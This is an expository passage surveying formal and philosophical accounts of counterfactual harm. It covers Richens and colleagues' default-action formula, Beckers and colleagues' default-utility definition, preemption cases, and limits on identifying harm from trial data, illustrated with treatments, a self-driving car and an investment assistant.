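Richens and colleagues make the alternative an explicit input. Whoever wants to measure harm names a default action, written ā. If an agent took action a in circumstances x and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action could have produced. U is the affected person's utility, and P is the probability of y* under the default action, given what actually happened. We can compute P using the same three steps as for Joe's exam score, with ā as the intervention. Swapping the two utilities inside the maximum gives the benefit.

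If we assume that each road would certainly have led to its outcome and take staying alive as the default, Ruth's death has an expected harm of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and an expected benefit of 2.5. The formula weights the closest worlds by probability, so an alternative with a one-in-a-billion chance hardly affects the result.

To judge an action before taking it, an agent averages the harm over the outcomes that the action might produce.

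### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent.

In their causal model, three independent factors determine each patient's fate. Half of all patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40 percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 percent are allergic to treatment 2. Out of 100 patients, we would expect the following:

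| Patients | Robust | Resistant to 1 | Allergic to 2 | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Either | No | Lives | Lives | Lives |
| 10 | Yes | Either | Yes | Lives | Lives | Dies |
| 24 | No | No | No | Dies | Lives | Lives |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Dies | Lives | Dies |
| 16 | No | Yes | No | Dies | Dies | Lives |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Dies | Dies | Dies |

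Eighty patients survive under either treatment, so an agent that maximizes survival has no reason to prefer one. Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is to leave patients untreated. Treatment 1 then has an expected harm of 0, because nobody who dies under it would have lived untreated. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because it kills the 10 patients in the second row, who would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 for this reason.

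Treatment 2 makes up for these deaths by saving 40 of the patients who would otherwise have died, while treatment 1 saves 30. The expected benefits are therefore 0.4 and 0.3. Subtracting the harm leaves 0.3 for both treatments, which is also their gain in survival over no treatment.

This holds in general. For any one patient, let D be the actual utility minus the utility under the default. Every number equals its positive part minus its negative part, so

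D = max(0, D) − max(0, −D)

The first term is the benefit and the second is the harm. Averaging over patients gives

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

as long as no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit.

### Giving harm extra weight

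To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the utility:

V = U − λh

The weight λ is the agent's harm aversion. Using the identity, the expected value of V for an action is

E[V | a] = E[U | ā] + E[b | a] − (1 + λ) E[h | a]

so each unit of expected harm has to bring 1 + λ units of expected benefit to be worthwhile.

When λ is zero, the default does not affect which action the agent chooses. Changing the default changes the harms and benefits, but it changes benefit minus harm by the same amount for every action, so their ranking stays the same. When λ is positive, harm counts for more than benefit, so changing the default can change the ranking.

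We can see this by recomputing the harms under other defaults. In the model above, a placebo does exactly what no treatment does. But Richens and colleagues also mention a trial where the untreated group receives additional care. Suppose this extra care saves a fifth of the patients who would otherwise die, whatever their resistance or allergy. The expected harms are then:

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
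|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Placebo with extra care | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Treatment 1 as standard care | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 as standard care | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Treatment 1 is harmless in the first row, slightly harmful in the second, and more harmful than treatment 2 in the last. With λ = 1 and no treatment as the default, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. If treatment 2 is the standard of care and therefore the default, treatment 1 scores 0.64 and treatment 2 scores 0.8, even though the patients and drugs are the same.

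For a question about what the drug itself does, Richens and colleagues would leave the extra care out of the comparison, which gives the first row again. The drawback, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *Quantifying Harm*, is that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They conclude that leaving patients untreated would be preferred to treatment 2. An agent that maximizes V has this preference only if λ is above 3, because treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5. If λ is that high and treatment 1 is unavailable, the agent withholds treatment 2, and half the patients die instead of a fifth. A value above 3 is plausible, since Richens and colleagues use weights of 10 and 100 elsewhere in the same paper.

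### Alice's investment

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice invests 80 dollars and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of 100 dollars each. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor K up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add 10 dollars to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back the 80 dollars. The default is to leave the investment alone.

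- An assistant that maximizes the expected return chooses K = 20. If Alice would have lost 100 dollars, she now loses 2,000.
- An assistant that also penalizes variance never makes the clever trade, even though the trade always leaves Alice better off. As its aversion to variance grows, it lowers K from 20 to 1.6 and then cancels the investment. Market swings count against it even when it did nothing to cause them.
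- An assistant that penalizes harm chooses K = 20 if λ is below about 11.9, and the clever trade if λ is higher.

The harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return below what she would get if it left the investment alone, but it isn't very cautious when harm has a moderate weight. With λ = 10, it still multiplies the investment by 20, although Alice has a 16 percent chance of losing money and any loss is 20 times larger. The expected harm of about 158 dollars is small next to the expected gain of 1,900 dollars.

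The assistant's choice depends on the default here too. At λ = 12, it makes the clever trade. If the default were to cancel the investment, the assistant would cancel under the same formula, because the trade could leave Alice with less than the 80 dollars she would have got back by default.

Richens and colleagues prove that designers can't reliably prevent needless harm by adjusting the reward instead of using counterfactuals, for example by penalizing deaths after treatment 2 more than deaths after treatment 1. For any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, there is some change in the environment after which maximizing that objective can lead to needless harm, even if the agent retrains. The proof assumes that no action is so attractive or unattractive that its outcome doesn't matter.

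In the example of the two treatments, if the allergy occurred only in patients who would have died anyway, treatment 2 would still save 80 of 100 patients, but its harm relative to no treatment would be 0. If the allergy occurred only in robust patients, the harm would be 0.2. Treatment 2 has the same survival rate in both cases, so a reward based on outcomes gives it the same score, and survival rates alone can't determine the amount of harm.

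### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues also applied their penalty to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published dose-response model, fitted to randomized trial data, that predicts how much symptoms improve at a given daily dose. They set the utility equal to this improvement and the default action to a dose of zero.

Without a harm penalty, the best dose was 19.3 milligrams a day, and with a penalty of λ = 100 it was 17.3. Near the best dose, giving up 0.2 percent of the improvement in symptoms cut the expected harm by half, and giving up 2 percent cut it by 90 percent.

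These percentages are less dramatic in absolute terms. The paper's formula and parameters give an expected improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 milligrams, and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Only about 4 patients in 1,000 would have worse symptoms on the drug than off it. This measure of harm also excludes side effects such as weight gain, because it covers only symptoms. The experiment shows that the penalty can be computed for a realistic model and that it shifts the recommended dose, but a doctor couldn't use the result to judge how harmful the drug is.

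### Can the default action do harm?

Taking the default action always has an expected harm of zero, because the comparison world then has the same action and background factors as the actual world, and therefore the same outcome.

Beckers and colleagues object that people can cause harm while doing what they ought to do. In their example, a doctor prescribes a medication, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original condition. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. But if the doctor was following clinical guidelines, the obvious default is to prescribe the medication, so the harm is zero under the formula.

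Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and needn't be the action that morality or the guidelines recommend. Trivially, no action is harmful compared with itself, just as no drug is more effective than itself. When people ask whether the medication harmed the patient, they normally mean compared with giving no treatment. Suppose that the patient died after receiving treatment 2. The patient must have been allergic, but there is still a one-half chance that they were robust, so the harm is 0.5 compared with no treatment, 0.8 compared with treatment 1, and 0 compared with treatment 2.

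The reply also works for failures to act. If a doctor ignores guidelines that require treatment 1 and the untreated patient dies, the harm compared with treatment 1 is 0.6, the chance that the patient wasn't resistant. If a passing stranger with no duty of care does nothing, the natural default is to do nothing, so the harm is 0 and the stranger has only failed to benefit the patient.

This answers the objection for someone judging a single past event, who can choose a default to suit the question. It helps a designer less, because the designer has to fix the defaults before the agent acts. If the default is standard care, the agent has no incentive to look for a less harmful alternative to the standard treatment, however large λ is. If the default is no treatment, it has no incentive to avoid neglecting patients. Immerman's requirement that the default be neutral would rule out one that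 kills allergic patients, but doing nothing isn't obviously neutral when a doctor has a duty to treat. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default.

They consider taking the largest harm over all possible defaults, which would avoid having to choose one, but reject this because treatment 1 would then count as harmful. Of the 100 patients, 16 die under treatment 1 and would have lived under treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues accept the conclusion that treatment 1 is harmful, and their definition uses a default level of utility instead of a default action.

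*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses no fixed default. It compares two actions at a time and counts a person as harmed if the action that is better on average turns out worse for that person. A guideline treatment can therefore cause harm even if it is the best available. But the action with the worst average result is never the better one in a pair, so leaving patients untreated would again count as harmless. Treatments 1 and 2 have the same average result, so the definition doesn't compare them.

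Some tasks have an obvious default. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies tools that narrow down a human expert's options, such as the possible labels for an image. The default is the expert choosing alone, so the tool does harm only if the expert would have been right without it and is wrong with it. This measure suits assessing what the tool adds, but it would be absurd for judging the expert, because an expert working alone can't do harm on it, however many mistakes they make.

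## Harm measured against a default level of wellbeing

The philosopher Ben Bradley found two problems with the comparative account that struck him as "very serious", ten years before Richens and colleagues published their formula based on it.

Preemption is one problem for the comparative account. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so the comparative account implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

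The other problem is distinguishing harm from failure to benefit. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say Batman only failed to benefit him.

No rival to the comparative account had won much support, so Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and concluded that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Hanna later defended the comparative account against the objections from preemption and failure to benefit. A default action helps with the golf clubs case, because keeping them can be the default, but not with the heart attack case, because Batman dies either way. Beckers and colleagues handle preemption with a more permissive test of causation. For failure to benefit, they add a default utility, a level of wellbeing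 below which an outcome can count as harm.

### Causing what would have happened anyway

The comparative account relies on the but-for test, under which something counts as a cause only if the outcome would have been different without it. Beckers and colleagues replace this test with a definition of causation from Halpern's work, which allows us to change the supposed cause while holding other variables at their actual values.

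Let H be 1 if Batman has the heart attack and C be 1 if the cannonball hits him. S is 1 if the heart attack kills him, K is 1 if the cannonball kills him, and D is 1 if he is dead:

S = H,  K = C × (1 − S),  D = max(S, K)

The middle equation says that a cannonball can't kill someone who is already dead. In the actual world H and C are both 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. There are two ways to take away the heart attack:

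- If we set H to 0 and recompute everything else, S becomes 0 and K becomes 1. Batman still dies.
- If we set H to 0 and freeze K at its actual value of 0, then S and K are both 0. Batman lives.

The second calculation is enough to make the heart attack a cause of Batman's death, just as holding the second robot motionless gave the first robot full credit for the vase. The result depends on including S and K in the model. With only H, C and D, the equation would be D = max(H, C), and freezing a variable could not keep him alive.

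The full definition is contrastive, which means that it names an alternative action and an alternative outcome. Action x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

1. Both x and o actually happened.
2. There is a set of variables, possibly empty, such that o′ would have happened if x′ had replaced x and those variables had kept their actual values.
3. The cause has no irrelevant parts. "Batman had a heart attack and wore a cape" is not a cause of his death if the heart attack alone meets the other conditions.

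Preemption could also matter for machines. In another of their examples, a military drone has to choose which of two camps to bomb. One houses refugees, and the other belongs to rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone chooses wrongly and bombs the refugee camp. The refugees would have died anyway, but the drone still seems to have harmed them.

### Falling below the default

To get from causation to harm, Beckers and colleagues give each outcome a utility u between 0 and 1 and add a default utility d. An action x with outcome o harms a person if it meets two conditions:

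- **H1:** u(o) is less than d.
- **H2:** For some alternative x′ and some better outcome o′, x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′.

It strictly harms the person if it also meets a third:

- **H3:** The outcome that x′ would have produced with nothing frozen is at least as good as o.

If being alive is worth 1, being dead is worth 0 and the default is to be alive, Batman's heart attack meets all three.

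The golf clubs example meets H2, since Robin would have had the clubs if Batman had given them away. But Robin has no apparent reason to expect a set of clubs, so the default is the utility of having none. Robin is at that level, so H1 fails and Batman did him no harm. Batman would harm Robin if Batman were a professional golfer, Robin had been his caddy for years, and Batman had bought him clubs at the start of every previous season. The default would then be the utility of having the clubs, and Robin would be below it.

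Suppose Batman considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The equation is the same as for the golf clubs, and the utilities can be too. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default includes a tip, so Batman harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, he doesn't. The causal model can't distinguish these cases, so the definition of harm has to use the default to distinguish them.

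H1 alone wouldn't be enough to establish harm. Some diseases allow only temporary relief, so even a successful operation leaves the patient below the default of good health, but the surgeon does no harm because no alternative would have been better.

### The car and the fence

Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. Its software steers it into the safety fence, which injures the passenger, Bob. Staying on course would have injured him much more severely. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back unhurt. The manufacturer's standard gives drivers 10 seconds to react, but the crash was only 8 seconds away.

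| Action | Result for Bob | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Steer into the fence (actual) | Injury | 0.5 |
| Stay on course | Severe injury | 0 |
| Alert Bob | No injury, if he is right | 1 |

The manufacturer's model contains only the first two actions. Hitting the fence preempts hitting the stationary car. If we suppose the car stayed on course but hold fixed that it didn't hit the stationary car, Bob is unhurt. Steering into the fence therefore harmed him, given a default of no injury. It did not strictly harm him, because staying on course would in fact have left him at 0. The manufacturer can admit the harm and argue that it was justified. This defence is available whenever an action causes harm but not strict harm, because the alternative would then have caused strict harm.

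Bob's model includes the third action, alerting him, which would have left him at 1 with nothing frozen, so H3 holds and the car strictly harmed him. The two sides can agree on what harm means and still reach different verdicts, because the definition can't determine whether Bob would have reacted in time or whether the software should have had the option of alerting him.

### How much harm

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues turn the definition into a number. For an alternative outcome o′ that meets the causal test, the harm is

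max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

and the harm of the action is the largest such figure over all the alternatives.

Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is 100 dollars and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. The usual tip is 20 percent, so the default is d = 0.2. Alice can tip only in cash, has 5 dollars with her, and has no cash machine nearby. Harm is measured from the usual tip or the most she could leave, whichever is lower. If she leaves all 5 dollars, she does no harm. If she leaves 1 dollar, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she had 30 dollars, a 1 dollar tip would cause a harm of 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19, and a tip of 20 dollars or more would cause none.

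The default for benefit can be higher than the default for harm. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring gifts worth 15 to 20 dollars, a gift worth less than 15 dollars harms the child, one worth more than 20 dollars benefits the child, and one within that range does neither. Under the default-action formula, by contrast, every difference from the default outcome is either a harm or a benefit.

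The choice of default also changes the harm counts for the two treatments that each save 80 of 100 patients. With no treatment as the default action, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10 patients. With being cured as the default utility, treatment 1 harms the 16 patients who die under it but would have lived under treatment 2, and treatment 2 harms all 20 patients it kills. Four of those 20 would have died whatever the doctor did, but they count as harmed because the drug killed them before the disease could. Without these 4 cases of preemption, the treatments would tie at 16, so this account supports the doctors' preference for treatment 1 only because it counts patients whom nobody could have saved.

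The formula's omission of H3 matters for the car, although Beckers and colleagues say H3 rarely matters. In the manufacturer's model, steering into the fence does a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Staying on course also does a harm of 0.5, because Bob ends up at 0 and could have had 0.5. Minimizing harm therefore gives no reason to injure Bob rather than injure him severely. If the fence left him at 0.4, the harms would be 0.6 and 0.4, and a car that minimized harm would drive into the stationary vehicle. Beckers and colleagues mention the option of setting the harm to zero whenever H3 fails. Steering into the fence would then do no harm, and the car would correctly choose it.

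The choice of default can also determine whether a safe option or a risky one is preferred. Suppose a medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery brings a full cure but has a small chance p of killing the patient. With full health as the default, minimizing expected harm favours the surgery. If the default is instead 0.5, because the patient is used to the medication, the medication does no harm and the surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p. Minimizing expected harm then means refusing the surgery even if p is one in a million. Beckers and colleagues present this as a reason not to gamble when a good enough outcome is certain, but few patients would want to be that cautious.

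### Comparison worlds that could not occur

In the world that shows the heart attack to be a cause, the cannonball hits a living Batman and doesn't kill him, which the model's own equations rule out. Bob's frozen comparison is equally impossible, since the car stays on course and doesn't hit what is in front of it.

Richens and colleagues argue that such worlds can produce false accusations. In their example, a soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to rescue him. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. Let R be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue:

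S₁ = R,  S₂ = 1 − R

The soldier survives only if R is 1 and both S₁ and S₂ are 0, a combination that never occurs under the equations. But if we hold S₁ at its actual value of 0 and set R to 1, S₂ becomes 0 and the soldier lives. The default has to be higher than the utility of death, or the sharpshooter who killed the soldier would have done no harm. So the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier by not attempting a rescue that was certain to fail. H3 doesn't block this verdict, because a real attempt would have ended in a death no worse than the actual one.

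Beckers and colleagues accept a similar comparison in a case where someone has to choose which of two children will live. If we hold the chosen child's survival fixed and switch the choice, both children live, so the definition implies that the choice strictly harmed the person who made it. That may be right, but it relies on a comparison with a world that nobody could have brought about.

An impossible world also gives the intuitive verdict on Batman, so the impossibility of these worlds can't be the whole objection. The difficulty is that the definition lets us freeze any set of variables, and one set that leads to a better outcome is enough to establish harm.

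### Following an action along chosen paths

Richens and colleagues handle preemption with what they call path-specific harm. The person assessing harm chooses both a default action and which causal paths to include. The default action then affects the outcome only along those paths, while along all others, variables respond as if the actual action had been taken. The harm formula is otherwise the same.

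In one example, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. If we replace the robbery with the default of leaving Bob alone and include every path, Eve takes the clubs, so the total harm is 0. If we leave out the path from Alice's action to Eve's, Eve behaves as she actually did and takes nothing. Bob keeps his clubs, worth 1 to him, so Alice's direct harm is 1.

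The account needs both direct and total harm because two cases with identical equations can call for different answers. Suppose Alice steals 1 dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing 2. Intuitively, Alice harmed Bob, which matches the direct harm of 1. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. Many people would say that Alice did not harm him, which matches the total harm of 0.

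For Bob's car, the direct harm of hitting the fence is 0.5 and the total harm is 0, which matches the earlier result of harm without strict harm. The accounts differ on the drowning soldier. The total harm of the officer's decision is 0. Leaving out the path to the first sharpshooter would give a positive figure, but nothing requires this, whereas the frozen-variable definition counts the decision as harmful if any such comparison exists.

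Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result, and ask for a principled way to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues reply that the paths are part of the question. Statisticians also have to specify paths when they measure the direct effect of a treatment. That reply works when people can discuss which question they are asking, but in a dispute over damages each side can choose the paths that suit it.

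Freezing also takes a lot of computation. Checking for harm can mean trying every set of variables, and the number of sets doubles with each variable added to the model. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small, but Richens and colleagues point out that even their own simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes its causal notion of harm from Beckers and colleagues but, instead of freezing variables, measures how often a decision would have led to a bad outcome in situations where a baseline decision led to a good one. This measure is easier to work with, but it would miss Batman's heart attack, because the baseline also ends in death.

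### Setting the level

Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for setting the default utility and regard this flexibility as an advantage. If people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life, we can describe them as disagreeing about the default. We can say the same of a family and a hospital that disagree about whether an AI system harmed a patient by missing a tumour that surgeons could have removed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) adopts the definition for writing safety specifications and describes the default as the expected or "normal" utility in a given scenario. Someone still has to set this value for every scenario the system might meet.

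In some cases, no natural choice of default works. Richens and colleagues describe a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief. The winner is still rich, so the theft counts as harm only if the default is higher than the utility of having half a jackpot, which few people ever reach. In another of their cases, Bob has 1 dollar, Alice steals 100 dollars through his credit card, and Eve gives him 100. If the default is the dollar he started with, Alice's theft counts as harmless. To make the harm equal to the theft, the default has to be at least 101 dollars, which is more than Bob ever had.

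Suppose Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who owes Bob nothing, keeps her clubs instead of giving them to him, and Eve robs him. For Eve to have harmed Bob, the default must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Alice harmed him too, since he would have been safe with her clubs. We can't avoid this by using a lower default for Alice than for Eve, because the default describes how well off Bob should be, whoever we are judging. Separate defaults for each person's conduct would solve the problem, but they would make the default utility much more like a default action.

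### Philosophers on harm since 2023

Defenders of the comparative account can accept that Batman harmed Robin by keeping the clubs but deny that the harm matters much morally. Neil Feit took this approach in 2019, giving harm a smaller role in ethics than philosophers usually do. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that his defence fails. If it does, the comparative account still needs a way to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them.

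Others keep a comparison but change the baseline. Immerman compares an act with doing nothing to the person. On this account, a man who controls an urge to do something far worse and chokes someone instead still harms the victim, who is better off than under the likely alternative but worse off than if the man had done nothing. Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply with a case in which Alexandra kicks Brianna while singing her a song so nice that it outweighs the pain. Brianna is better off than if Alexandra had done nothing to her, so on Immerman's account the kick was harmless. The comparative account correctly counts the kick as harmful, because without it Brianna would have heard the song and avoided the pain.

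The case is also a problem for a default utility. If the default is how Brianna would have felt if left in peace, she is above it, so H1 fails and the kick counts as harmless.

Johansson and Risberg also consider comparing a world where someone performs only the act in question with one where they do nothing. This comparison gives the right answer about the kick but fails when someone injects two chemicals that cause great pleasure together and great pain separately. Each injection would count as harmful, although leaving out either one would have caused great pain.

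Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, again uses the past as the baseline, so an event harms people if it causes them to be worse off than before. In Immerman's example of a patient whose treatment only slows a disease, the treatment doesn't count as harm because the disease causes the decline. The account counts Batman's heart attack as harm but not keeping the golf clubs. The waiter is a harder case, because going without a tip doesn't obviously leave him worse off than before.

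*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* traces the objections about preemption and choice to a shared mistake, evaluating every act by the same criterion. It revises the comparative account to give priority to the alternatives relevant in a situation. Alastair Norcross goes further and holds that whether an act harms someone depends on the context in which people discuss it, so that no acts harm at the fundamental level. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard comparative account against his critique. Beckers and colleagues let the default utility vary with context, which brings them closer to Norcross, at least in cases like the tip.

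Adam Wingårdh raises a broader objection in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), arguing that these accounts fail in most ordinary cases as well as in contrived ones. In most cases of harm, he says, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without it nor true that the victim would not have been. Beckers and colleagues avoid part of this problem, because H2 requires only that some available alternative would have led to something better. We don't need to know what the Joker would have done instead of spraying one of Batman's eyes, as long as leaving him alone was an option. But the model's equations must still determine how each alternative would have turned out. If that depends on chance, as it did for Pitcovski and Peet's driver with her untossed coin, there may be no fact for the equations to describe.

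## Why harm rates are uncertain and can rank treatments in a circle

Even if there is always a fact about how each alternative would have turned out, we may not be able to learn it from data. A large enough randomized trial shows what share of patients survive with a treatment and what share survive without it, because chance decides who gets it. But the trial doesn't show how many patients the treatment harms, meaning how many die with it but would have lived without it, because we observe only one of these outcomes for each patient. Treatment 2, which cures 80 percent of patients and kills the rest, could therefore harm 0, 10 or 20 percent of all patients, and the survival rates would be the same in each case.

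### The range that a trial allows

Let p₀ be the share of patients who would do well without the treatment, p₁ the share who would do well with it, and h the share it harms. Three facts limit h:

- Everyone the treatment harms would do well without it, so h is at most p₀.
- Everyone the treatment harms does badly with it, so h is at most 1 − p₁.
- Patients who would do well either way count equally in p₀ and p₁, so p₀ − p₁ is the harmed share minus the helped share. The helped share can't be negative, so h is at least p₀ − p₁.

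Together these give

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

For treatment 2, p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.8, so h lies between 0 and 0.2. Depending on the allergy pattern, h can equal either endpoint, so the survival rates alone cannot narrow this range.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example from website testing. If half of users click on a link in the old version of a page and half click on it in the new version, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made one half of users start clicking and the other half stop. Kallus argues that an average effect of zero doesn't show that a change is harmless.

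Information about the users can narrow the range. Suppose half of them are young, and 80 percent of the young click on the old version but only 20 percent on the new one, while the rates are reversed for older users. The change harms 60 to 80 percent of the young and 0 to 20 percent of the old, or 30 to 50 percent overall. The overall lower limit is above zero only because fewer of the young click on the new version. The range shrinks to a single number only in unusual cases, when everyone within each group would respond the same way to at least one of the two versions.

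Kallus applied the method to a French trial of job counselling. Switching from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share of people back at work within six months. The results alone were compatible with the switch harming nobody. But when the analysis included information about the participants, the lower limit on the share harmed was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so the switch would leave some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work.

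### Three tuberculosis treatments

Knowing everyone's outcomes under every option would remove this uncertainty, but not a second problem, which Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*. Their invented example concerns patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that can later become active and kill. There are six possible outcomes, ranked from worst to best:

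1. death within a year
2. extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, which resists strong antibiotics
3. multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, which resists weak antibiotics
4. latent tuberculosis
5. a cure with side effects
6. a cure without side effects

| Option | Possible outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get the extensively resistant form (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
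| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get the multidrug-resistant form (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

If the utility of an outcome is its rank, all three options have the same expected utility. Counting the patients who gain and lose gives a different picture. Strong antibiotics leave a patient worse off than no treatment only if latent tuberculosis would otherwise have remained latent and instead becomes extensively resistant. Half of the patients on strong antibiotics get the resistant form, but up to a sixth of all patients could be people who get it and would otherwise have died. So strong antibiotics harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients and benefit the rest. The same reasoning covers the other pairs:

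| Comparison | Share who benefit | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong antibiotics instead of no treatment | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics instead of strong ones | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| No treatment instead of weak antibiotics | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

Suppose doctors switch whenever a new option benefits at least as many patients as it harms. They would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment.

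Uncertainty doesn't cause this circle. Sawant and Stensrud also describe a population in which we know every patient's outcome under every option. Scaled down to six patients, the ranks are:

| Patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

(The paper's appendix prints outcome 6 for weak antibiotics in the third row, but only 3 fits its trial results.) Four of the six do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, four do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and four do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. Patients who do well under one option also tend to do well under the others. Some statisticians assume this pattern to narrow the range of possible harm, but the options can still rank in a circle when it holds.

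### One baseline for every comparison

Sawant and Stensrud measure harm against the current standard of care, so the baseline changes with every switch. If we use one baseline throughout, each option gets a single score, and single scores can't form a circle. Here the score is the number of patients, out of six, who benefit minus the number harmed:

| Baseline | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
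|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Strong antibiotics | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Weak antibiotics | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Each baseline gives a clear ranking, but each puts a different option first. The rankings also ignore how the two options that aren't the baseline compare with each other. For example, with no treatment as the baseline, strong antibiotics rank first and weak ones last, although four of the six patients would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones.

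Sawant and Stensrud attribute the circle to a rule that counts small and large changes equally, so escaping death counts no more than avoiding side effects. The harm formula of Richens and colleagues does take size into account. If we use the ranks as utilities, every switch brings the six patients a total gain of 4 and a total loss of 4, so no option is better overall. But an agent that gives harm any extra weight would then stay with whichever option is the default.

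Giving harms extra weight has a similar effect on the counting rule. Suppose a new option must benefit at least w patients for each one it harms. When w is between 1 and 2, the results of the two trials don't determine whether to adopt either antibiotic. When w is above 2, the rule doesn't allow a switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, or from strong antibiotics to weak ones. Sawant and Stensrud add that using the same w in both trials still treats small and large harms alike.

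Maximizing expected utility avoids the circle without a baseline, but the ranking of treatments depends on the utility scale. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first, then weak ones, then no treatment. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Both scales rank the outcomes in the same order, and choosing a suitable scale can produce any ranking of the three options. Someone therefore has to decide how much worse drug-resistant tuberculosis is than latent tuberculosis, but that decision is at least about the patients' lives rather than which treatment came first.

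*Potential Outcome Rankings for Counterfactual Decision Making* (2025) also notes that the best action on average need not be best for each individual, and proposes alternative rules based on people's potential outcomes. One such rule is to choose the option that is best for the most people. This rule can't rank options in a circle, but here it produces a tie, because each option is best for two of the six patients.

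### Whether unseen outcomes should count

*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) distinguishes counterfactual harm, which follows the comparative account, from interventionist harm. A treatment does interventionist harm to a patient if it lowers expected utility among patients who share that patient's relevant known features. A trial can measure interventionist harm directly.

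The best argument for the counterfactual definition is that an average can hide serious losses to individuals. Sarvet and Stensrud report that Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang interpret "first, do no harm" to mean that sparing a patient whom the treatment would kill is worth more than treating a patient whom it would save. A utility based only on what happens to patients can't express this preference, because it counts all deaths equally.

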